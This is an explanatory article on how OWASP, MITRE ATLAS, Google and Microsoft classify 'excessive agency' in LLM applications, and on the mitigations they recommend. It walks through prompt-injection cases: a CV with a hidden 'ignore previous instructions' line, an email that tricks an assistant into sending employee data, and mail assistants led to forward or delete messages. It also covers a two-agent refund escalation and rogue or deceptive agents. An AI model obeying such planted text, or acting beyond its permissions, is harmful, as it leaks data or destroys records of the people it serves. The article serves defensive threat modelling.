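# Excessive agency in industry security taxonomies for LLM applications

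## What a security taxonomy does, and how an agent's actions differ from a leak

Excessive agency is a weakness in which software built on a large language model (LLM) gives the model more power to act than its job requires, so a wrong or manipulated output can delete files, move money or send messages. The name comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software security problems. OWASP's LLM list is one of several schemes that security teams use to sort what can go wrong in LLM applications. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS. Google publishes a map of AI risks, Microsoft publishes a list of ways agents fail, and a few other writers and companies sort agents by what they can do.

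A security taxonomy names and groups problems so that the people who build a system and the people who test it can use the same terms. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. The grouping matters as much as the names because an LLM application can do harm in two different ways. It can pass information to someone who is not entitled to it (data leakage), or it can alter a record, file or account balance without permission from the user or the system's owner (an unauthorized state change).

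### How a tool call works

An LLM by itself produces only text. To do anything more, it needs a tool, which is a function or outside service that the application makes available to it (OWASP's older texts use the word "extension"). Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer supplies a list of tools and specifies the inputs each one takes. When a task needs a tool, the model only outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Code outside the model, usually the developer's own, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses the result to produce an answer or another request, and the loop continues until its output contains no requests.

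An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives examples of tools a model might be offered, such as getting today's weather for a location, accessing the account details for a user ID, and issuing a refund for a lost order. Each is presented to the model in much the same form, as a name, a description and a set of arguments. The weather lookup is harmless, but the account lookup returns private data and the refund spends the company's money. Nothing in the basic mechanism marks the refund as the more serious call, so a developer who wants extra checks on it has to write them into the code that sits between the model's request and the operation.

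### How outside text steers the call

Tool results enter the same stream of text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which an LLM follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

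David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how LLMs work. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and it does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters commands where the application expects ordinary input. Engineers solved that by sending the input separately, so that the database can never run it as a command. Current defences for LLMs try to detect malicious text or train the model to prioritise real instructions over anything in the data. David C thinks it very possible that these defences will never fully solve the problem.

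The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants text where the system will read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed, through attacks on Bing Chat and several test applications, that planted text could control whether and how an LLM called other services. An attacker can leave the text on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email it to somebody whose assistant reads the mail. Tool results are a particularly good place to plant text. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, points out that a tool's output may describe what the agent should do next, so an agent that treats the output as an authority will act on it.

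The attacks have become subtler since 2023. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring, but partway down it claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles and tells it to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time with one particular user request, which asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of now fail because the model refuses. However, the company considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025), and Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026).

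If some injections will always succeed, the damage depends on what the agent can do after one succeeds. David C argues that the damage can be no worse than what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Decades before LLMs, security engineers called a program in this situation a confused deputy, meaning that someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the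 write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Similarly, an agent that reads email acts with its owner's authority while taking in text from anyone who can email the owner. Hardy proposed solving the compiler's problem with a "capability", a token that both identifies one file and authorizes writing to it. The program would have to present the right token each time. David C is less hopeful about LLMs, calling them "inherently confusable". In this view, a designer can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but should look for another technology if the remaining risk is too high.

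The usual way to lower the impact is least privilege, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Hardy's compiler broke this rule because it needed to write to one file in the directory but could write to all of them. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the rule to an agent that recommends products. The agent may need to read one table of a database, but it should not be able to access the other tables or insert, update or delete records.

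Least privilege has a limit, because some agents cannot do their job without a dangerous permission, such as permission to post to social media. For these agents, OWASP recommends human approval, meaning a person must confirm the action before it runs.

### Leaks and changes

Information security has long divided harm by which property of the information it damages. The standard division appears in NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), a bulletin on how US agencies should rate their systems:

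- Confidentiality is lost through unauthorized disclosure.
- Integrity is lost through unauthorized modification or destruction.
- Availability is lost when something disrupts access to information or a system, or its use.

Agencies rate the potential impact on each property separately, as low, moderate or high, so the ratings can differ. In NIST's example, an agency might rate the impact of disclosing public information as low, but the impact of losing its integrity or availability as moderate. Falsifying a public page can do real damage even though the page contains little to leak.

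Data leakage is a loss of confidentiality. Unauthorized state changes are mostly losses of integrity, and a deletion usually causes a loss of availability too. These categories fit payments imperfectly, because a fraudulent transfer alters an account record, but the main harm to the victim is the lost money.

It is tempting to equate leaks with reading and damage with writing. The two distinctions are separate, as this grid shows:

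| | Leaks data | Does not leak data |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only** | A tool for reading one user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's, and the agent shows a user somebody else's files | A tool looks up today's weather |
| **State-changing** | A mailbox assistant forwards private mail to an attacker | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation |

The weather tool comes from OpenAI's guide and the other cases from OWASP's entry. A leak often depends on a write, as the mailbox assistant shows. Its only job is to summarise incoming mail, but the developer has picked a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email then gets the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Sending is a state-changing action, since it puts a message in someone else's inbox that the owner may be unable to recall. If the tool can only read,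 the injected text still reaches the model, but the agent cannot mail anything out. The same restriction does not help the document reader, which is already read-only. It needs to log in as the individual user, with that user's permissions.

Opening a link doesn't fit neatly into one row. It looks like reading, but the address can carry information to whoever runs the site. OpenAI therefore counts following a link among the actions that can become dangerous when an agent has read untrusted content. A safeguard in ChatGPT detects when a link would send information from the conversation to a third party, and either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request.

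That safeguard addresses the attack OpenAI sees most often, an attempt to get a secret out of a conversation. It would not detect a deletion, because nothing confidential leaves in the lower right cell. Hardy's billing file belongs in this cell because the user who destroyed it learned nothing from it. A refund that a customer obtains by falsely claiming that an earlier one never arrived belongs there too. For that case, OpenAI describes a different kind of protection, a fixed limit on the refunds a customer can be given.

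Some research on attacks now separates the harm of a leak from the harm of an agent's actions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues sorted threats into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability, and included unwanted tool use mainly as an example of intrusion. *ClawGuard* (2026), which describes a defence for tool-using agents, lists data exfiltration, unauthorized actions such as file deletion, and financial manipulation under separate headings. *AgentSecBench* likewise has separate tests for privacy leakage and for whether an agent selects an action that its policy excludes.

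### Weaknesses, techniques, risks and failure modes

The industry schemes do not all count the same kind of thing, and this accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between them.

OWASP lists weaknesses, which are design properties that exist before anything goes wrong. Its definition of excessive agency applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so a hallucination and an attacker's email can expose the same weakness. OWASP identifies the root causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

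ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, following the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older list of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an attack, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique as the "how". The wording of ATLAS assumes an attacker throughout. For instance, MITRE's entry for the Execution tactic opens with "The adversary is trying to".

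Google lists risks, which are harms that might occur. Assessing a risk means considering threats and weaknesses along with the value of what is exposed and the strength of existing controls. Microsoft lists failure modes, an engineering term for the particular ways a system can go wrong. According to its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Microsoft built its first list through a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected agents, and included safety failures as well as security ones.

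Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a shared folder. One document contains a hidden instruction to delete everything in the folder. The agent's file tool can delete files, and the agent follows the instruction. Reviewers using different taxonomies could label this incident differently and all be right. An OWASP reviewer would record excessive agency, because a summariser doesn't need a delete function. The closest technique in MITRE ATLAS is *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. In Google's terms, the agent took a rogue action. A Microsoft tester might record cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.

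An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, such as when a user asks it to clear out old drafts and it misunderstands and deletes the whole folder. The OWASP entry still applies in this case, but the ATLAS technique does not because no adversary used it.

Greshake and colleagues organized their taxonomy by threat rather than technique so that it would remain useful as techniques and models improved. The trade-off is that threat categories are less detailed. "Fraud" will still be a sensible heading in ten years, but it gives a defender much less to look for in a log than a description of how the attacker proceeds.

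### Who publishes the schemes, and who relies on them

The publishers overlap more than the number of schemes suggests. ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft drew up in 2020 with MITRE and 11 other organisations, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). OWASP's list is a community project for developers, data scientists and security professionals. Its third edition came out on August 4, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The ranking relies heavily on practitioners' judgement. Prompt injection came first, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Governments also use the list. David C, writing for the British cyber security agency, cites prompt injection's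 top position as a sign of its importance.

Developers use the schemes for threat modelling, which means working out how a system could fail before it is attacked. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) tells them to check, for each failure mode, whether it can occur in their system and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Microsoft also says its seven new categories should be mandatory for red teamers, the testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf. Onyx Security, a vendor and so an interested party, says customers and suppliers use ATLAS techniques to compare products, and it recommends ATLAS for checking whether a threat model is complete.

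Microsoft says its taxonomy is not a compliance checklist, but an auditor with limited time or a buyer filling in a questionnaire will tend to treat any published list as one. If the list has a detailed entry for stolen data and none for mistaken deletion, the supplier will have to answer questions about data theft, but quite possibly nobody will ask whether the agent can delete the customer's files.

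## OWASP's Excessive Agency entry, 2023 to 2026

OWASP's Excessive Agency entry, which covers mistaken deletion, has been on its LLM list since 2023, but its number has changed with every edition. It was LLM08 in 2023, LLM06 in the 2025 edition (published in November 2024) and LLM03 in 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, points out that the old numbers are now misleading, because LLM06 in the current list is Unbounded Consumption, an entry about runaway computing costs. A finding filed last year as "LLM06" therefore needs the year beside it. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition August 3, while Infosecurity Magazine dates it August 4.

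### Changes in the wording

The definition has changed little. The 2023 version covered unexpected or ambiguous outputs and named the same three root causes. The 2025 edition added "manipulated" outputs to the definition. It also added a trigger, a compromised peer agent (another agent in the same system that an attacker has taken over). Respan's summary of the 2026 entry matches the 2025 definition almost word for word.

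The vocabulary changed more. OWASP wrote "plugin" in 2023 and mostly "extension" in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2026 mitigations uses "tools". The 2025 revision was inconsistent. In its mail scenario, OWASP calls the same software an extension and then a plugin within one sentence.

A larger change came in 2025, when OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design, a separate entry in the 2023 edition. According to Respan, the dropped entry's contents moved into two surviving entries, with Excessive Agency covering what a tool can do and Supply Chain covering where it came from.

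The 2026 mitigations also seem firmer about where the controls belong. According to Respan's summary, credentials and "state-change capability" should sit in trusted code outside the model, with least privilege for each operation. Privileged calls should pass through a deterministic policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same request. The engine rechecks each call's intent and arguments at execution. The 2025 text expresses the same idea more loosely, using the phrase "high-impact actions", which could cover leaks as well as deletions.

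### The three root causes

Excessive functionality means that an agent's tools can do things the job does not need. In OWASP's first example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository but picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, the team tries out a tool during development and replaces it with a better one but forgets to remove the original, so the agent can still call it. In the last, the developer intends an open-ended tool to run one particular shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but the tool does not block others.

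Excessive permissions concern the account a tool uses. OWASP describes a tool for reading data that logs in to a database with an account that can also update, insert and delete records. These extra rights are dangerous if the tool's "read" function has a flaw or accepts free-form queries, because the database will carry out anything the account is allowed to do. OWASP's other example is the document reader from the previous section, which logs in with an account that can open every user's files.

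Excessive autonomy means that nothing outside the model checks a high-impact action before it happens. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Three of these six examples mention deleting or modifying something, one involves reading other people's files, and two don't specify the harm. The examples therefore lean towards unauthorized state changes, although OWASP says excessive agency can affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on which systems the application can reach.

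An accident often requires several of the causes at once. For an agent to wipe a document repository by mistake, its tool must have a delete function, the tool's account must have the right to delete, and the deletion must not require anyone's approval. Fixing any one of these can prevent the deletion, which is useful because a developer may control only one of them. A company that buys a closed third-party tool can't remove its delete function, but it can give the tool an account without deletion rights.

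### Measures that prevent and measures that limit damage

OWASP says that eight of its recommendations can prevent excessive agency, and that the other two will not prevent it but can reduce the damage.

| Measure | OWASP's example or explanation | Effect, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize tools | An application with no need to fetch web pages gets no tool for fetching them | Prevents |
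| Minimize functions within tools | A tool for summarising mail has no delete or send function | Prevents |
| Avoid open-ended tools | To save output, the agent gets a tool that only writes files, instead of one that runs shell commands | Prevents |
| Minimize permissions | The account behind a shopping assistant can read one table of products | Prevents |
| Act in the user's context | A tool that reads a user's code makes that user log in, with the narrowest access that works | Prevents |
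| Require approval | The tool that publishes social media posts asks the user first | Prevents |
| Complete mediation | The downstream system checks every request against policy, so the LLM never decides what is allowed | Prevents |
| Sanitise inputs and outputs | Developers follow OWASP's secure coding standard and test the code for flaws | Prevents |
| Log and monitor | Staff look for undesirable actions and respond | Limits damage |
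| Limit the rate of actions | Fewer bad actions fit into a given period, which leaves more time to notice them | Limits damage |

"Prevent" overstates what some of these measures do. The first five restrict what the agent can do, so they work however badly the model behaves. Complete mediation is nearly as strong if the policy is correct, because the check happens in software that an injected instruction cannot override. Approval works only if the person reads what they are approving. Sanitising inputs is the weakest of the eight against prompt injection, which no filter reliably catches. Approval and sanitising arguably belong in the second group.

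The two measures that limit damage, rate limiting and monitoring, depend on each other. A rate limit doesn't help much if no one is watching, and monitoring can come too late if the agent finishes in seconds. By May 2026 the draft of the new edition had widened rate limiting into "circuit breakers", which halt the agent, slow it down or call in a human when it crosses a threshold. The threshold could be a number of calls or the running total of one of the tool's inputs. For a refund tool, that could mean stopping the agent after it has refunded a certain amount of money, which is much closer to the actual harm than the number of refunds.

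### Where the entry meets its neighbours

Data leakage has its own entry, Sensitive Information Disclosure, which has been second on the list since the 2025 edition. It covers confidential, regulated or proprietary data that reaches an unauthorized channel. Respan reports that the channels in the 2026 edition include tool-call arguments, logs, the model's reasoning and the timing of its responses.

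The disclosure entry and Excessive Agency overlap because OWASP defines the first by the harm and the second by the design flaw that permits it. An assistant that forwards private mail to an attacker discloses the text through the arguments of a call to the "send" function. If the assistant never needed to send mail, this is also excessive agency. If the assistant deletes the mail instead, only Excessive Agency applies. The list has no entry for unauthorized changes as a class of harm, so a reviewer has to classify them by their cause.

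Excessive Agency is distinct from Improper Output Handling, which covers applications that pass model output to another component without checking or cleaning it. For example, a support agent's reply might contain a script, and the company's website might display the reply in a way that makes the customer's browser run it. Excessive Agency applies if the same agent makes a correctly formed request for a refund the customer is not owed, and the refund tool issues it. Every component has then handled the output as its designer intended, and the fault is that the agent had the power to issue the refund.

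OWASP's example of a tool that should run one shell command but allows others could reasonably be classified either way. The tool has excessive functionality, as OWASP says, but it also fails to check the model's output.

An LLM application can leak data without the model using a tool. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that Improper Output Handling now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output. An injected instruction can make the model include an image whose web address contains private data, and the user's software sends out that data when it loads the image.

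Misinformation, a fourth entry, covers output that is wrong but credible enough for a person or program to act on. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that checks a codebase and files tickets for anything broken. The assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the problem. Filing a ticket changes state, and OWASP lists hallucination as a trigger of excessive agency, so this incident also fits two entries. Under Misinformation, the team would make the assistant verify its claims before acting, while under Excessive Agency it would remove the assistant's ability to file critical tickets on its own.

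### The mail assistant, step by step

OWASP's one full attack scenario in the 2025 entry is the mail assistant from the previous section, which only needs to read mail but has a tool that can also send it. Once the attacker's email is in the inbox, the attack takes three steps:

1. The assistant reads the message in order to summarise it, and the model treats the instructions in it as its own.
2. The model requests a search of the inbox for sensitive information, and the tool returns the results.
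3. The model requests an email to the attacker's address with those results in it, and the tool sends it.

OWASP matches one fix to each root cause. The developer can remove the excess functionality by choosing a tool that only reads mail. To remove the excess permissions, the developer can have the assistant log in through OAuth with a read-only scope. OAuth lets users give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password, and the scope sets the limits of that access. For the excess autonomy, OWASP suggests that the user review every draft and press "send" personally. It adds that rate limiting the sending function would reduce the damage.

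Now suppose that the tool can delete mail as well, and the attacker's message tells the assistant to delete everything in the inbox. OWASP's measures, exactly as it words them, give different results:

| Measure | Against forwarding | Against deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that can only read mail | Stops it | Stops it |
| A read-only OAuth scope | Stops it | Stops it |
| The user reviews and sends every draft | Stops it if the user notices | No effect |
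| A rate limit on sending | Slows it | No effect |

The first two measures also work against deletion because they allow the assistant to take only specified actions. They protect more completely against deletion than against theft. An assistant with read-only access cannot delete anything, but it could still leak mail through an automatically loaded image in its summary. Removing only the "send" function would leave the deletion attack possible.

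The other two measures apply only to outgoing mail, so they don't cover deletion, but both can be adapted. OWASP's general advice is to require approval for any high-impact action, and it gives unconfirmed deletion as an example of excessive autonomy, so the gap is only in the scenario. Deletions are harder for the user to review than drafts, though. A draft that would send the user's private mail to a stranger looks wrong at a glance, but a request to delete 400 messages looks much the same whether they are junk or ten years of correspondence.

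A rate limit might work better against deletion than against theft. A single stolen email can contain everything the attacker wants, while the harm from deletion is proportional to the number of messages deleted. If the tool deletes one message per call and the limit is ten calls an hour, a user who notices after two hours has lost 20 messages. The limit has to count messages, though, because a limit on calls is useless if the tool accepts a whole folder in one call.

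A similar accident can happen without an attacker. A user asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters, and it deletes invoices from the same senders. This assistant needs to be able to delete mail, so the developer has to rely on approval and rate limits. Deleted mail can sometimes be restored from a backup or a trash folder, whereas nobody can retrieve mail from an attacker. Backups or a way to undo actions would be the obvious help here, but OWASP's 2025 entry includes neither among its ten measures.

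### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, it kept the practitioner vote and added data on real incidents. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to weigh in the decision.

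The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders justify these weights by arguing that one noisy year of data should not overturn the collective judgement of practitioners. They say a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
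|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Close to the record | Close to the vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | Pointed upwards | Pointed upwards | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

OWASP presumably combined scores of some kind, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low rank in the record. It cannot have simply averaged the positions. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, so its weighted average would be at least 3.5. If disclosure was second in both, its average would be 2 and it would have taken first place.

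Commentators disagree about which entry's vote and record matched most closely. In a statement in OWASP's own press release (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says it was Excessive Agency. Invicti says the same in one passage but elsewhere calls disclosure the only entry on which the two fully agree. Respan also makes both claims, but adds that OWASP's stated confidence is highest for disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the finding of a close match on disclosure to the OWASP report itself. The better-supported reading is that vote and record matched most closely on where disclosure belonged, and that both supported moving Excessive Agency up. Companies that sell protection for agents have a commercial interest in the finding about Excessive Agency.

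The rise is unsurprising. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents with memory and access to files had become normal by 2026. Practitioners would notice that change, and incident databases would reflect it.

### What the incident record can miss

OWASP's 2026 figures came from public databases, which are skewed because they contain only the incidents that somebody noticed, reported and described well enough to sort. Even the widely used CVE catalogue of software flaws does not promise to cover every public disclosure, as Jericho (2015) noted in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, a post for another vulnerability database. The 2026 figures do avoid a problem that Miessler, who has led an OWASP project, sees in OWASP's rankings more broadly,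 which is that vendors contribute data reflecting whatever their products and training look for. Miessler thinks no spreadsheet calculation can make such data scientific.

The record probably undercounts unauthorized state changes more than leaks, though nobody has measured by how much. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, and an agent that deletes its own company's files because someone gave it too much access may involve no product flaw. The company can also restore the files and tell no one. When customers' personal data leaks, the company often has a legal duty to report it, and outsiders may find the data even if the company doesn't report the leak. The counts also depend on how the classifiers treated incidents like the mail assistant's, which fit two entries.

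OWASP argues that prompt injection still belongs in first place because the public record of incidents is incomplete. It describes a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the low count understates the danger. This is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if injection were rare, or if people recorded its results under other headings. For example, a leak caused by an injected email may well enter a database as a leak. The same argument could, in principle, justify any entry that practitioners feared and the record did not support. Comparing systems with strong and weak defences would be a better test.

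Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If so, better detection by models is a poor explanation for the low count of prompt injection. The defence that works would have to be the kind OWASP now recommends throughout the list, which is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards. In that case, the controls in the Excessive Agency entry help explain the low count.

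Misinformation, by contrast, has many incidents and few votes. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes that practitioners are preoccupied with attackers, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The figures fit the claim about practitioners, but they don't show which failures are most expensive, because OWASP ranked entries by number of incidents, not cost. Still, a high count for mistakes without an attacker is some evidence that an agent's power matters even when no one is trying to abuse it.

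### The case for more agency

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks the industry will draw the wrong lesson from the entry's rise. Maccherone argues that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to do so. Restricting the AI for safety also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps, which leaves the organisation with a less capable and less secure system. The argument relies on the claim that reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release because its behaviour is fixed, but cannot fully inspect an agent because it produces its behaviour afresh on every run. Maccherone would focus on sensing failures quickly, finding their cause and using that feedback to let the system adapt so they do not recur.

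Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic data cited in Maccherone's talk abstract, *The Cure for Excessive Agency Is More Agency*. Maccherone argues that this refutes the idea of having a human approve the agent's actions.

An overall approval rate does not measure how often users reject harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, and the user rejects 70. The approval rate is 93% whether those 70 include all ten harmful requests or none. A rate that high does suggest that users see many requests they have no reason to refuse, and people in that position tend to stop reading. OWASP recommends requiring approval only for high-impact actions, which would produce fewer prompts than asking about every step.

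Approval is also only one of OWASP's measures, and the objection is much weaker against the others. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth, interviewed for the same ReversingLabs article, argues that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. If a fooled agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, Hayes says, the breach becomes a log entry. Pete Pickerill of the database company Liquibase adds that for agents on live systems, checks must happen outside the model. Neither was replying to Maccherone, but their position answers the point about inspection, because an organization can decide which records an agent's account can open without predicting what the agent will do.

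Mend.io argues that self-repair cannot replace outside limits, because the fault that causes a component to do damage may also affect its judgement of what needs fixing. Mend.io sells independent checking of AI-written code, so the argument suits its business, but it holds up well in the mail scenario. An assistant that has accepted an attacker's instruction as its own has no reason to treat the resulting email as a failure, and anything it learns afterwards comes too late to stop that email.

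The dispute depends on whether the power an agent needs for repairs is also the power that does the damage. A mail summariser doesn't need a delete function to repair itself, so removing the function doesn't hinder repair. But an agent that maintains a company's live software has to be able to change that software, and a faulty change is the harm to avoid. Maccherone's objection is strong for agents of this second kind. Even then, a company can let the agent repair a copy and require outside tests before the change reaches customers. Maccherone accepts containment in principle, but mainly worries that companies will hear "contain the damage" and simply add another approval step.

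### A component or an actor

The 2026 edition also limits the whole LLM list to risks that arise while a model is a component inside an application. Once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences, the risk belongs to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list first published in December 2025. Invicti reports that the Excessive Agency entry now cross-references that list.

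Excessive Agency is hard to place on either side of this boundary. OWASP says the weakness arises when an LLM can call functions or connect to other systems, so every instance involves a model with tools. The entry nevertheless stayed on the LLM list and rose three places, which suggests that OWASP does not consider a model an actor just because it has tools.

Mend.io suggests sorting systems by three questions: whether the system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. The mail assistant calls tools and can write to one outbox, but it doesn't need to remember anything between sessions. It has some features of an actor, but OWASP uses it to illustrate the component list. The boundary seems to be a matter of degree. Respan reports that many real incidents fall on it and that OWASP advises reading both lists.

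xmuruaga's *LLM06* (2026), an edit to the 2026 draft submitted in May, would have added an attack that is hard to fit into a list about components because it passes through two agents. A user with no authority to approve refunds asks a support agent to prepare a large one. The support agent passes the task to a finance agent, which runs under a privileged account and issues the refund because it treats the support agent as trusted. Both agents stay within their own permissions, and the attack can work without injected text, but the user obtains a refund they had no right to request.

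This is another confused deputy problem, with the authority split between two programs. Checking each agent separately would miss it, because the excess permission appears only when one agent acts on behalf of another. The proposed remedy is to pass the original user's identity and permissions along the whole chain, so that the last system can check whether that user may have the refund. Respan and Invicti do not mention the change in their summaries of the finished edition.

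## OWASP's threat lists for agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications grew out of a longer catalogue, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), which OWASP first published in February 2025 and revised that December to match the new list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that the project "had already talked about excessive agency" but needed to go deeper into agents. The project did this by splitting excessive agency across several entries.

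The Top 10 has 2026 in its title, but the current edition is still the one from December 2025. The page where OWASP (2025) offers the list links to documents from as late as August 2026 but shows no sign of a revised list.

According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, the list's review board included two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team and a security specialist from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft's list of failure modes refers to OWASP's threats document. OWASP's list is therefore not independent of the other schemes, so agreement between these publishers is weaker evidence than it looks.

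### The numbered threats

The threats document is a reference for threat modelling. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts 15 threats in the February version, and the December revision has 17. The additions appear to be T16, on abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and T17, on compromised suppliers. One passage in the revision, presumably left over from February, still says that supply chains need no new threat because the LLM list covers them.

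OWASP groups the threats under six questions about the agent:

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | Goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), untraceable actions (T8) |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucinations (T5) |
| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), unexpected code execution (T11), protocol abuse (T16), supply chain compromise (T17) |
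| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing (T9) |
| Does it need people to do its job? | Overwhelmed human reviewers (T10), manipulation of users (T15) |
| Do several agents interact? | Poisoned communication (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on the group of agents (T14) |

The questions let a team quickly discard irrelevant threats. For example, a team whose mail summariser has no memory and works with no other agents can skip two of the six groups. However, none of the questions covers what the tools can change, so a team with a read-only search tool and a team with a payment tool both answer yes to the third question and get the same six threats.

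OWASP links three of the threats to Excessive Agency. It says that the LLM entry "partially" covers tool misuse and privilege compromise, and that a rogue agent can exploit excessive agency in a multi-agent system. The entry covers the first two only partially because agents keep memory between sessions, delegate work to each other and gain permissions as they run. For example, an agent may inherit access from a user's session, so a review of its permissions at launch can be out of date an hour later.

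The catalogue also treats human approval as a target for attack. Under T10, an attacker floods reviewers with requests or creates false time pressure until they approve things without reading them. OWASP's remedy is to automate low-risk decisions and reserve human review for high-risk anomalies. OWASP thereby partly concedes Maccherone's objection to approval prompts, but its remedy relies on software to identify the low-risk decisions.

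### The ten entries

The Top 10 condenses this material. The descriptions below draw on Berenstein (2025), in *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026*, and on a shorter summary by the identity company Auth0.

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way |
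| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with access that it inherited, borrowed or kept too long |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, template or agent from a third party is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent produces or passes on harmful commands, and a computer runs them |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False data in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions |
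| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone intercepts, fakes or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault in one agent spreads through others |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because they trust the agent |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended function |

The three root causes of excessive agency are still recognisable in this list. Surplus functions mostly fall under ASI02, surplus permissions under ASI03, and surplus autonomy under ASI10 and ASI08. ASI05 covers running arbitrary code, the most open-ended function. No entry is specifically about unauthorized changes or about leaks.

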